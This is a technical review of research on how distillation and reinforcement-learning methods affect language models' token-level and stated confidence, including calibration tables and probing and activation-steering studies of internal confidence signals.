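Researchers use "on-policy distillation" for two setups. In one, the teacher is a separate, stronger model that reads the same question as the student. In the other, the teacher is the student's own network, prompted with extra information that the student does not see, such as the solution. When a problem is hard, a separate teacher can spread its probability over several continuations, whereas a self-teacher that has the solution will usually favor continuations that lead to it.

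The two main studies differ in both the teacher they use and the signal they measure. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an outside teacher and measured how concentrated the token distributions are. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang and colleagues), which contains the propositions on privileged context, used self-teachers and measured stated confidence. Any difference in their results could come from the teacher, the signal, the model or the subject.

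### One model trained in three ways

Li and colleagues started three training runs from the same chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and drew the math problems from the same mixture of two collections:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated long solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer.
- In on-policy distillation, the same 32-billion-parameter teacher scored the student's own solutions.
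- In RLVR, the student trained with GRPO and had no teacher.

Their confidence score uses the 20 most probable tokens at each position, $V_{20}$:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v \in V_{20}} \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A peaked distribution gets a high score because it leaves very small probabilities for the other 19 candidates. With two candidates instead of 20, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score doesn't depend on which token the model writes. It has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy. The study therefore tests only discrimination, and a model could become far more certain of everything during training without affecting the results.

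### Confidence before the reasoning

Before a model starts reasoning, the only available score is for the first token of its response. Li and colleagues tested whether this score was higher on problems the model could solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many sampled responses was right.

| AUROC before reasoning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average |
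|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |
| RLVR | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |

On-policy distillation improved the ranking on average, and supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher's solutions made it slightly worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the RLVR model is poor at assessing difficulty before it reasons. However, an AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative. The RLVR model's first-token distribution tended to be more peaked on problems it went on to fail, so reversing the score would give an average AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distilled model's 0.644. A developer would need some graded problems to discover that the score should be reversed.

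The MATH500 column is the most reliable because that set has 500 problems. The RLVR model solved 87% of the 40 AMC problems, so its AUROC of 0.180 there depends on only about five failures. The first token of a long solution is often a stock opening, and training can change that opening for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

### Confidence during and after the reasoning

A low score partway through a response could be a reason to stop generating it. Li and colleagues averaged the score over a sliding window about a tenth as long as a typical response, and stopped a response when the average fell below a threshold. They raised the threshold until the model used 30% of the usual number of tokens. If the score is informative, the responses that were not stopped should be more accurate than the full set.

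On the two AIME exams, accuracy rose by 8.1 and 8.5 percentage points for the supervised model, 5.7 and 5.0 for the distilled model, and 1.3 and 3.0 for the RLVR model. Li and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning gives the best signal for early stopping. Its advantage over distillation is modest, because the distilled model gained more on MATH500 (6.6 points against 4.6) and the two models' final accuracies were within half a point of each other on both AIME exams.

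The researchers averaged the score over all tokens in each complete response and compared three ways of choosing a final answer from 256 responses to each problem.

| Average accuracy (%) | Vote among all responses | Vote among the top 10% by score | Response with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 54.4 | 47.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
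| RLVR | 57.4 | 62.8 | 56.9 |

Only the RLVR model clearly benefited from discarding low-scoring responses. About half of its average gain came from AIME 2025, an exam with 30 problems, but its accuracy on MATH500 also rose from 83.2% to 86.7%. For the supervised and distilled models, counting every vote worked better. The share of votes for an answer is its semantic confidence, so in these two models agreement between responses was a better guide to the correct answer than how peaked the token probabilities were.

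Li and colleagues plotted the average score of right and wrong AIME 2024 responses from beginning to end. In the supervised model, right responses scored higher almost throughout. In the RLVR model, right and wrong responses were indistinguishable at first and then separated. In the distilled model, right responses scored higher early on, but wrong responses scored higher by the end. The researchers report the same patterns on the other three problem sets.

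The distilled model's score worked better when it was computed from only the first 60% of each response. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.0% for the vote among the top 10% and from 53.2% to 56.1% for the single highest-scoring response, but both were still below the ordinary vote. For the RLVR model, computing the score from the last 40% of each response raised the best result to 63.5%. Li and colleagues chose these intervals by looking at AIME 2024, so only the other three sets are independent tests.

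The cause of the late reversal is unknown. One possibility is that some responses got stuck repeating themselves, which would produce very peaked distributions and wrong answers, but the researchers report no check for this. The comparison is also limited because each method was trained only once, and the five repetitions resampled just the responses. The RLVR objective included a small entropy term, which normally rewards less peaked distributions and so directly affects the quantity in the score. The supervised and distilled runs differ in both the text and the training signal, since the student imitated the teacher's text in the supervised run and received token probabilities for its own text in the distilled run.

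### Confident tokens and the distillation loss

The usual loss for on-policy distillation has a property that may preserve excess confidence. In a common version, training uses only the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the token the student wrote, $p_S$ and $p_T$. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

$$-(\log p_T - \log p_S)(1 - p_S)$$

The factor $1 - p_S$ is close to zero when the student is nearly certain, so the token's probability barely changes even if the teacher disagrees. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced this loss with one that treats each token as a yes-or-no prediction of whether it comes next. The gradient is then $p_S - p_T$.

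| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, Bernoulli loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

In this example, the usual loss corrects the unlikely token more than 30 times as strongly as the overconfident one. Both losses have zero gradient when the two models agree, so they have the same target, but they correct different disagreements first.

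In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve math problems, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher. About 72% of the student's tokens had a probability above 0.9. These tokens received about 2.4% of the total gradient under the usual loss and 46.5% under the Bernoulli loss. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 44.4% with the usual loss and 51.8% with the Bernoulli loss. The difference persisted across three training seeds, and also when the researchers scaled the Bernoulli loss so that the first update was the same overall size as under the usual loss. With three other pairs of teacher and student, the gain was only 1.0 to 2.1 points.

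The Bernoulli loss also lowered token confidence. When Cao and colleagues had every trained student score the same fixed text, the Bernoulli student had moved the most probability out of the range above 0.9. The usual loss changed this range much less. The difference was larger in text the students wrote themselves. Stronger training on confident tokens made the student less certain of them on balance because the teacher's corrections often lowered their probabilities.

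The researchers also measured semantic confidence on MATH500, defined as the share of eight samples that gave the most common answer. The Bernoulli student had a lower ECE than the student trained with the usual loss, and its most common answer was correct more often. This is weaker evidence than the shift in token confidence because the comparison has no confidence intervals, eight samples allow only a few confidence values, and the higher accuracy could account for part of the change in ECE.

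Weak correction of confident tokens could contribute to the late reversal that Li and colleagues found, because training would do little to lower the high probability a student had come to give a wrong line of reasoning. But they used a different version of the distillation loss, and no one has tested this explanation.

### Teacher probabilities or teacher text

A teacher's full distribution contains information about uncertainty that its most probable token does not. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students trained on the full distribution were calibrated against the real data. Students trained only on the teacher's most probable token were calibrated as predictors of that token, but not against the real data.

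Suppose a teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and these match the data. If training always uses the first token as the label, the student learns to give it a probability near 1. The student then predicts the teacher's top choice accurately, but that token is right only 70% of the time. Text that the teacher writes at temperature 1 would preserve the 7-to-3 ratio over many examples. A lower temperature shifts the ratio toward the first token, and filtering for correct answers can distort it further.

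A student trained to copy a teacher's full distribution can also copy its miscalibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher with a mean token confidence of 74.5% got 44.7% of multiple-choice questions right, which made it overconfident by 30 percentage points. A student trained on its probabilities was overconfident by 21 points, with a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. Another student was trained on the output of a probe, a small classifier applied to the teacher's internal activations. It had a mean confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, a gap of 6 points. These figures are averages, so overconfidence on some questions could be offset by underconfidence on others.

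Reverse KL, the form of the loss that favors a teacher's most probable responses, can be used without damaging calibration when the teacher and student see the same prompt. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used it with outside teachers to train students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. It reports better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, training on the teacher's text, or training on the teacher's token probabilities for existing text. The paper argues that a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL pushes the student to cover all of it, so the student also gives probability to poor responses, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's most probable responses.

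### Stated confidence after self-distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested self-teachers on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They trained and tested the models on chemistry questions and on tool use, where a model must choose the right function of a software service and fill in its inputs. The SDFT teacher's prompt contained an expert demonstration, and the SDPO teacher's prompt contained one of the model's own successful responses. Each model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer.

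| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Strict ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | None | 0.310 | 0.897 | +0.587 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 0.491 | 0.972 | +0.481 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 0.806 | 0.935 | +0.129 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | None | 0.647 | 0.971 | +0.324 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 0.676 | 0.996 | +0.320 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 0.662 | 0.973 | +0.311 | 0.504 |
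| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | None | 0.338 | 0.831 | +0.493 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 0.452 | 0.882 | +0.430 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 0.630 | 0.949 | +0.319 | 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | None | 0.544 | 0.911 | +0.367 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 0.676 | 0.981 | +0.305 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 0.680 | 0.985 | +0.305 | 0.494 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the starting model, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDFT, for example, raised confidence by 7.5 percentage points and accuracy by 18.1, so the gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1. ECE and the Brier score also improved in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that self-distillation made overconfidence worse and widened the gap.

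The narrower gap is limited evidence, partly because the starting models were already close to the top of the confidence scale and had little room to rise. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's confidence could have risen by at most 2.9 points. That test also seems to have had only 68 tasks, since most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/68. The change from +0.324 to +0.320 came from two more correct answers and a slightly higher mean confidence, and is far too small to count as an improvement.

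Qwen3-8B was still severely overconfident on tool use after SDFT. Its mean confidence was 0.996, but it got about a third of the tasks wrong. Even if its confidence in every correct answer was 1, its average confidence in the wrong ones was at least 0.988.

The last column of the table shows strict pairwise ranking (SPR), Zhang and colleagues' own measure of discrimination. It is the same as AUROC except that ties get no credit instead of half credit.

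SPR rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell in two. The largest change was the fall from 0.396 to 0.085 when Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use with SDFT. This fall mostly reflects ties between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model states 1.0 for all 46 right answers and for 20 of the 22 wrong ones, and something lower for the other two. Its SPR is $2/22$, or about 0.09, while its AUROC is about 0.55. A collapse in SPR therefore means that the model nearly always states the same number, which makes the number almost useless for choosing answers to check. It doesn't mean that wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones.

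### Is the privileged context responsible?

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, which uses no privileged context. Comparing the two methods can help show whether the self-teacher had any effect beyond that of reward training. They don't report mean confidence for GRPO, but it can't exceed accuracy plus ECE.

| Model and task | ECE, GRPO | ECE, SDPO | Highest possible mean confidence, GRPO | Mean confidence, SDPO |
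|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.353 | 0.286 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.970 | 0.985 |

In three of the four cases, SDPO produced higher mean confidence than GRPO could have, which is consistent with a self-teacher passing on its certainty. But SDPO also had lower ECE in three cases, because it was more accurate in them.

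Part of the rise could also come from copying the confidence in the teacher's prompt. The printed example for SDFT contains 1.0 and the one for SDPO contains 0.8, so if copying were the main cause, SDFT should consistently lead to higher stated confidence. It did for Qwen3-8B but not for Olmo-3-7B. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the numbers in the training data matter. Its student models stated confidence in line with whichever labels they had trained on, including on subjects outside the training data.

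The propositions in *The Illusion of Certainty* also predict sharper token distributions, but the experiments report only stated confidence, so they don't show whether self-distillation made the probabilities of the answers more extreme.

An outside teacher can also train stated confidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes a method in which the student writes its reasoning, an estimate of reliability and an answer, and a stronger model supplies token probabilities for all three. The teacher has no solution in its prompt, so its estimate has to come from the question and the student's reasoning. That estimate could still be too high for the student if it reflects what the stronger model could solve. None of these studies isolated the effect of the teacher, which would require training the same student once with each kind of teacher and measuring both stated confidence and token probabilities.

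### Larger models, new tasks and further training

Zhang and colleagues repeated SDFT on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Mean stated confidence stayed near 1.0 at every size, including the smallest, which got nearly half its answers wrong. The overconfidence gap was smaller in larger models because they were more accurate. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was already 0.897 and 0.971 on the two tasks before training, so self-distillation isn't the only cause of the high confidence.

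The accuracy gains that narrowed the gap largely disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained a model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, the gap was wider than the starting model's in all four cases.

| Trained on → tested on | Gap before training | Gap after training | Change in accuracy | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tool use → chemistry | +0.587 | +0.594 | +0.057 | +0.064 |
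| Olmo-3-7B, tool use → chemistry | +0.493 | +0.574 | −0.009 | +0.072 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry → tool use | +0.324 | +0.329 | +0.015 | +0.020 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry → tool use | +0.367 | +0.372 | −0.044 | −0.039 |

The only large change is in the second row, where training on tool use raised Olmo's confidence on chemistry by seven points without making it better at chemistry. In the other three rows, the gap grew by less than one point, so the evidence for harm on new tasks comes mainly from one model and one direction of transfer.

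Zhang and colleagues trained each model on one task, continued training it on another, and tested it on the second. The gap was wider than for a model trained only on the second task in three of the four cases, and slightly narrower in the other. It was clearly narrower than the starting model's in two cases, about the same in one and wider in one. SPR was below the starting model's in all four cases, though by only 0.002 for Olmo on tool use. It was lowest for Qwen3-8B on tool use, at 0.000, meaning that no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one. Mean confidence in that case was 0.999.

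Zhang and colleagues call this "calibration forgetting". In machine learning, forgetting usually means a model gets worse at an earlier task while it learns a new one. These tests measured confidence on the later task, so they don't show whether the models lost calibration on the earlier one.

### Doubt in the reasoning text

Self-teachers can also remove doubt from the reasoning itself. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 difficult math problems, varying the extra material in its prompt. The paper counted how many times the model used ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

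| Extra material in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written with the full solution at hand | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution in its prompt, the model used about 95% fewer words of doubt. Most of this drop came from shorter responses, but the frequency of these words also fell to about a third of what it was without the solution. A student model that imitates these responses learns to write as if it had the solution in its prompt.

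Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the responses without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in its prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the effect of wording separately, using training responses that models wrote without seeing solutions but under an instruction to express no doubt. Fine-tuning on these responses lowered AIME 2024 accuracy in all five models, including a drop from 80.0% to 43.3% in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

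On-policy training had similar effects. SDPO with full solutions reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly and increased the number of words of doubt. Adding a penalty for those words to GRPO made responses shorter and less accurate, though the harm was smaller than with SDPO. This suggests that losing the words contributed to the decline in accuracy. The decline was worse when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's than when they stayed fixed, probably because each model became more confident by learning from the other.

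These losses on mathematics seem to conflict with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry collection they examined has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the same types appear in training and testing. Their own math training used 14,000 different problems, and the tests contained unfamiliar ones. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO learned up to 128 problems quickly while its responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, the shorter responses began to hurt its performance relative to GRPO.

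In the chemistry runs, the overconfidence gap narrowed because accuracy rose on familiar kinds of questions. Self-distillation lowers accuracy on varied math problems, so the gap would widen there if stated confidence rose as it did in chemistry. Kim and colleagues counted words of doubt but did not ask the models to state their confidence, so this prediction is still untested.

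## Evidence from inside the model

A model that states 97% confidence in a wrong answer may have no information that the answer is wrong, or it may have that information and not use it when it states its confidence. In the second case, training would only have to connect the stated confidence to something the network already computes. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone, so they examine the network's activations, the values it computes between input and output. They can do this only with models whose weights they have.

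### Probes and steering

At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, written $h$ here. A linear probe is a weighted sum that reads some quantity from this list:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers run the model on questions they can grade, record $h$, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that the score matches a label, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score rises as $h$ moves in the direction defined by the weights $w$.

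If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about the label, but the rest of the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the label. For example, if a model gets most arithmetic questions right and most chemistry questions wrong, a probe that only detects the subject will predict fairly well which answers are correct.

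Activation steering tests cause and effect. Researchers average the activations from cases with high stated confidence, subtract the average from cases with low stated confidence, and add a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If stated confidence rises with $\alpha$, activity along $v$ can influence it. But a large $\alpha$ may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The vector could also represent an assured tone or a preference for large numbers instead of an estimate of accuracy. Activation patching, a related method, copies $h$ from one run into another, so the inserted values are at least ones the network produced.

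### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but that their stated confidence does not reflect it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MATH (competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. They then trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, using activations from the end of each prompt.

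Their detailed results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. At one layer, the accuracy probe's score correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine between the two sets of weights was below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine of 0 means that two directions are at right angles, so the probes used nearly unrelated directions.

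Two probes can have a cosine near zero and still carry the same information. Suppose one probe uses only the first number in $h$ and the other uses only the second. Their cosine is 0, but if the two numbers always rise and fall together, the probes rank every question identically. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding ten directions for each quantity. Removing the accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation between the two groups was 0.40. The two quantities are therefore largely separate in this model, with some overlap.

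The result also depends on how the researchers define a direction. When they used the difference between average activations in high and low cases, the cosine was +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and −0.63 for one that asked for both confidence and a solution. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with rating it. However, the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the prompt or from some preparation for the task.

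### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar built their steering vector by comparing high and low confidence ratings of the same question, which they obtained with prompts that encouraged caution or assurance. This keeps question difficulty out of the vector, but it also excludes the differences in confidence between questions that a model would need to report its accuracy. The vector therefore controls how high the rating is, regardless of the question.

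| Mean stated confidence (%) | α = −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, MATH | 18.2 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| Mistral base, MATH | 23.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen base, MATH | 29.3 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama chat, vector from base | 11.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Mistral chat, vector from base | 37.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
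| Qwen chat, vector from base | 38.6 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.6 |

A vector built from MATH also changed stated confidence on the other three question sets. The effect was large in Llama, where confidence on MMLU rose from 3.6% to 76.2%, and small in Qwen, where it rose from 58.3% to 68.8%.

The researchers combined the probe with steering to improve calibration. For each MATH question, they used the probe to predict the model's accuracy before the model answered, then chose the steering strength that would make the model state that number on average. This reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

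In this method, all the information about accuracy comes from the probe, which the researchers trained on graded answers and rescaled on further graded questions. Steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate. A developer could instead display that estimate directly or fine-tune the model to state it. The result shows that activations can predict accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but not that the model could report its accuracy unaided. The researchers tested calibration only on MATH.

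### What post-training leaves in place

The last three rows of the table show that a vector from a base model also steers stated confidence in its chat version. Post-training therefore preserved at least part of the mechanism that sets stated confidence. But in the Llama and Qwen chat models, confidence started near 88%, and a steering strength of −0.25 lowered it by only two points. The large drops required adding a vector at least half as long as a typical activation, which may push the network well outside its normal range.

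Miao and Ungar take the transfer as a sign that overconfident chat models still encode accuracy information that isn't reflected in their stated confidence. This experiment can't establish that, because they transferred the stated-confidence vector and not the accuracy probe. A direct test would apply the base model's accuracy probe to the chat version and check whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones.

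In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for accurate stated confidence and compared the network before and after. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which confidence digits each layer favored. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability toward low digits when the answer was wrong, while the activations as a whole stayed similar to those of the original model. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already there. That is plausible, but the late layers could also have learned from the reward which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong.

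### When the model forms its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether a model evaluates its answer only when someone requests a rating. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the instructions for rating confidence. Activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break can't reflect the request that follows.

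Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the later rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The model therefore seems to form the evaluation as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it when writing the number.

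This is probably not the only route. In a shorter version of the prompt, blocking the final position from reading the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Most ratings stayed the same after either change. Experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small also suggested that the line break plays a role.

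Gemma's stated confidence reflected more than its token probabilities. The six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence still predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

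The additional content may concern the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In Kumaran's experiments, described earlier, stated confidence predicted a model's later decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across eight models. For the four models that answered without reasoning, he then removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

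Kumaran found the same split inside Gemma 4 31B. He trained two probes on activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probe that predicted whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. The model's stated confidence and token confidence combined predicted correctness about as well as the second probe. The two probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

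This result doesn't support the idea that the model contains a much better estimate than the one it states. The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast with Miao and Ungar. MATH ranges from easy exercises to hard competition problems, so a good deal about the model's chance of success can be judged from the question. Kumaran's questions were about obscure facts, and their difficulty is harder to judge from the wording.

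In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal confidence affects a model's decision to abstain. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. On 500 of these questions, Gemma 3 27B abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. The steering vector was at most 6% as long as a typical activation, so this is stronger evidence of how the model normally works than Miao and Ungar's experiments, which changed activations by large amounts.

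The steering result is harder to interpret because the vector partly encodes the tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues built it by comparing cases where the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option differed a lot with cases where they differed little. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers, but the model uses those probabilities to choose, so this nearly restates the outcome.

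Steering also only slightly improved the model's choice of which questions to answer. When it answered 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token confidence.

Post-training could have produced this pattern. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may reward confidence signals that regulate caution and style but are not closely tied to correctness. He did not test this, and a test would require repeating the experiments on models from before and after each training stage.

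### Errors a model makes consistently

Developers can train a better signal if the existing ones are poor guides to correctness. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, measured as the probability the model had originally given to the right option. They fine-tuned each model together with a probe on its last layer, using science questions from MMLU-Pro, medical exam questions from MedMCQA, or generated arithmetic problems. They then tested it on categories they had left out of training.

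The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the probe's score after training had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this difference could come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number.

The researchers then asked what the probe's score was tracking. They compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are over $M$ options:

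$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is entropy. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

| Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test covered topics further from the training data. Averaged over the ten models, the trained score followed accuracy more closely on arithmetic and consistency more closely on medicine and science. For models trained on arithmetic, the score switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on the other subjects. Across individual questions, the score also followed consistency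 more closely the further a question was from the training data.

A probe placed halfway through the network still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so the consistency signal wasn't simply a copy of the probabilities the network was about to output. Training seems to give the model a general way to estimate how concentrated its answers are, along with a record of how well it does on familiar kinds of questions.

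This can make errors that a model makes every time hard to detect. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 unfamiliar questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. If nothing in the activations separates the 80 from the 20, the best estimate of the chance that a sampled answer is right is about 0.78 for every question. That estimate is calibrated on average, but the 20 errors get the same score as the right answers, so no threshold can separate them. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the model repeats the same mistake. On MedMCQA, the trained Qwen model gave high scores to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option.

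Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's internal signals may not reveal errors learned from its training text, because a false belief can leave the same signal as a true one. Earlier studies disagree. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues that found no internal difference between correct answers and errors based on wrong stored knowledge. It also cites Orgad and colleagues, who reported that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

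Post-training can make the problem worse by concentrating the probabilities. In the earlier example of reward training, the probability of an answer that is right 60% of the time rose from 0.60 to 0.92. Output consistency would rise from 0.03 to 0.60 with no gain in the accuracy of the top answer. A probe that tracks consistency would need new graded data after such training, because otherwise its estimate of accuracy would rise too.

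### Question difficulty or self-knowledge?

Every accuracy probe is trained on graded answers, so it could learn which questions are hard and predict accuracy from that, without reading any belief the model has about its own answer. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's accuracy from another model's activations. For example, they trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations as it read a question to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly. This probe can use only information that a model other than Llama can get from reading the question.

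The experiments used three chat models, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full sets, probes on another model's activations predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own activations, except for one of the three models on factual questions. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe on another model's activations could be picking up that other model's information about its own success.

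To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons. The advantage grew in later layers, as it would if the signal came from retrieving a particular fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

Miao and Ungar tested calibration only on MATH, one of the two mathematics sets. Their method might have worked about as well with another model's activations. Their probe can still be useful, since a calibrated estimate based on difficulty helps a user decide how far to trust an answer. But its success is weak evidence that the model has an internal estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

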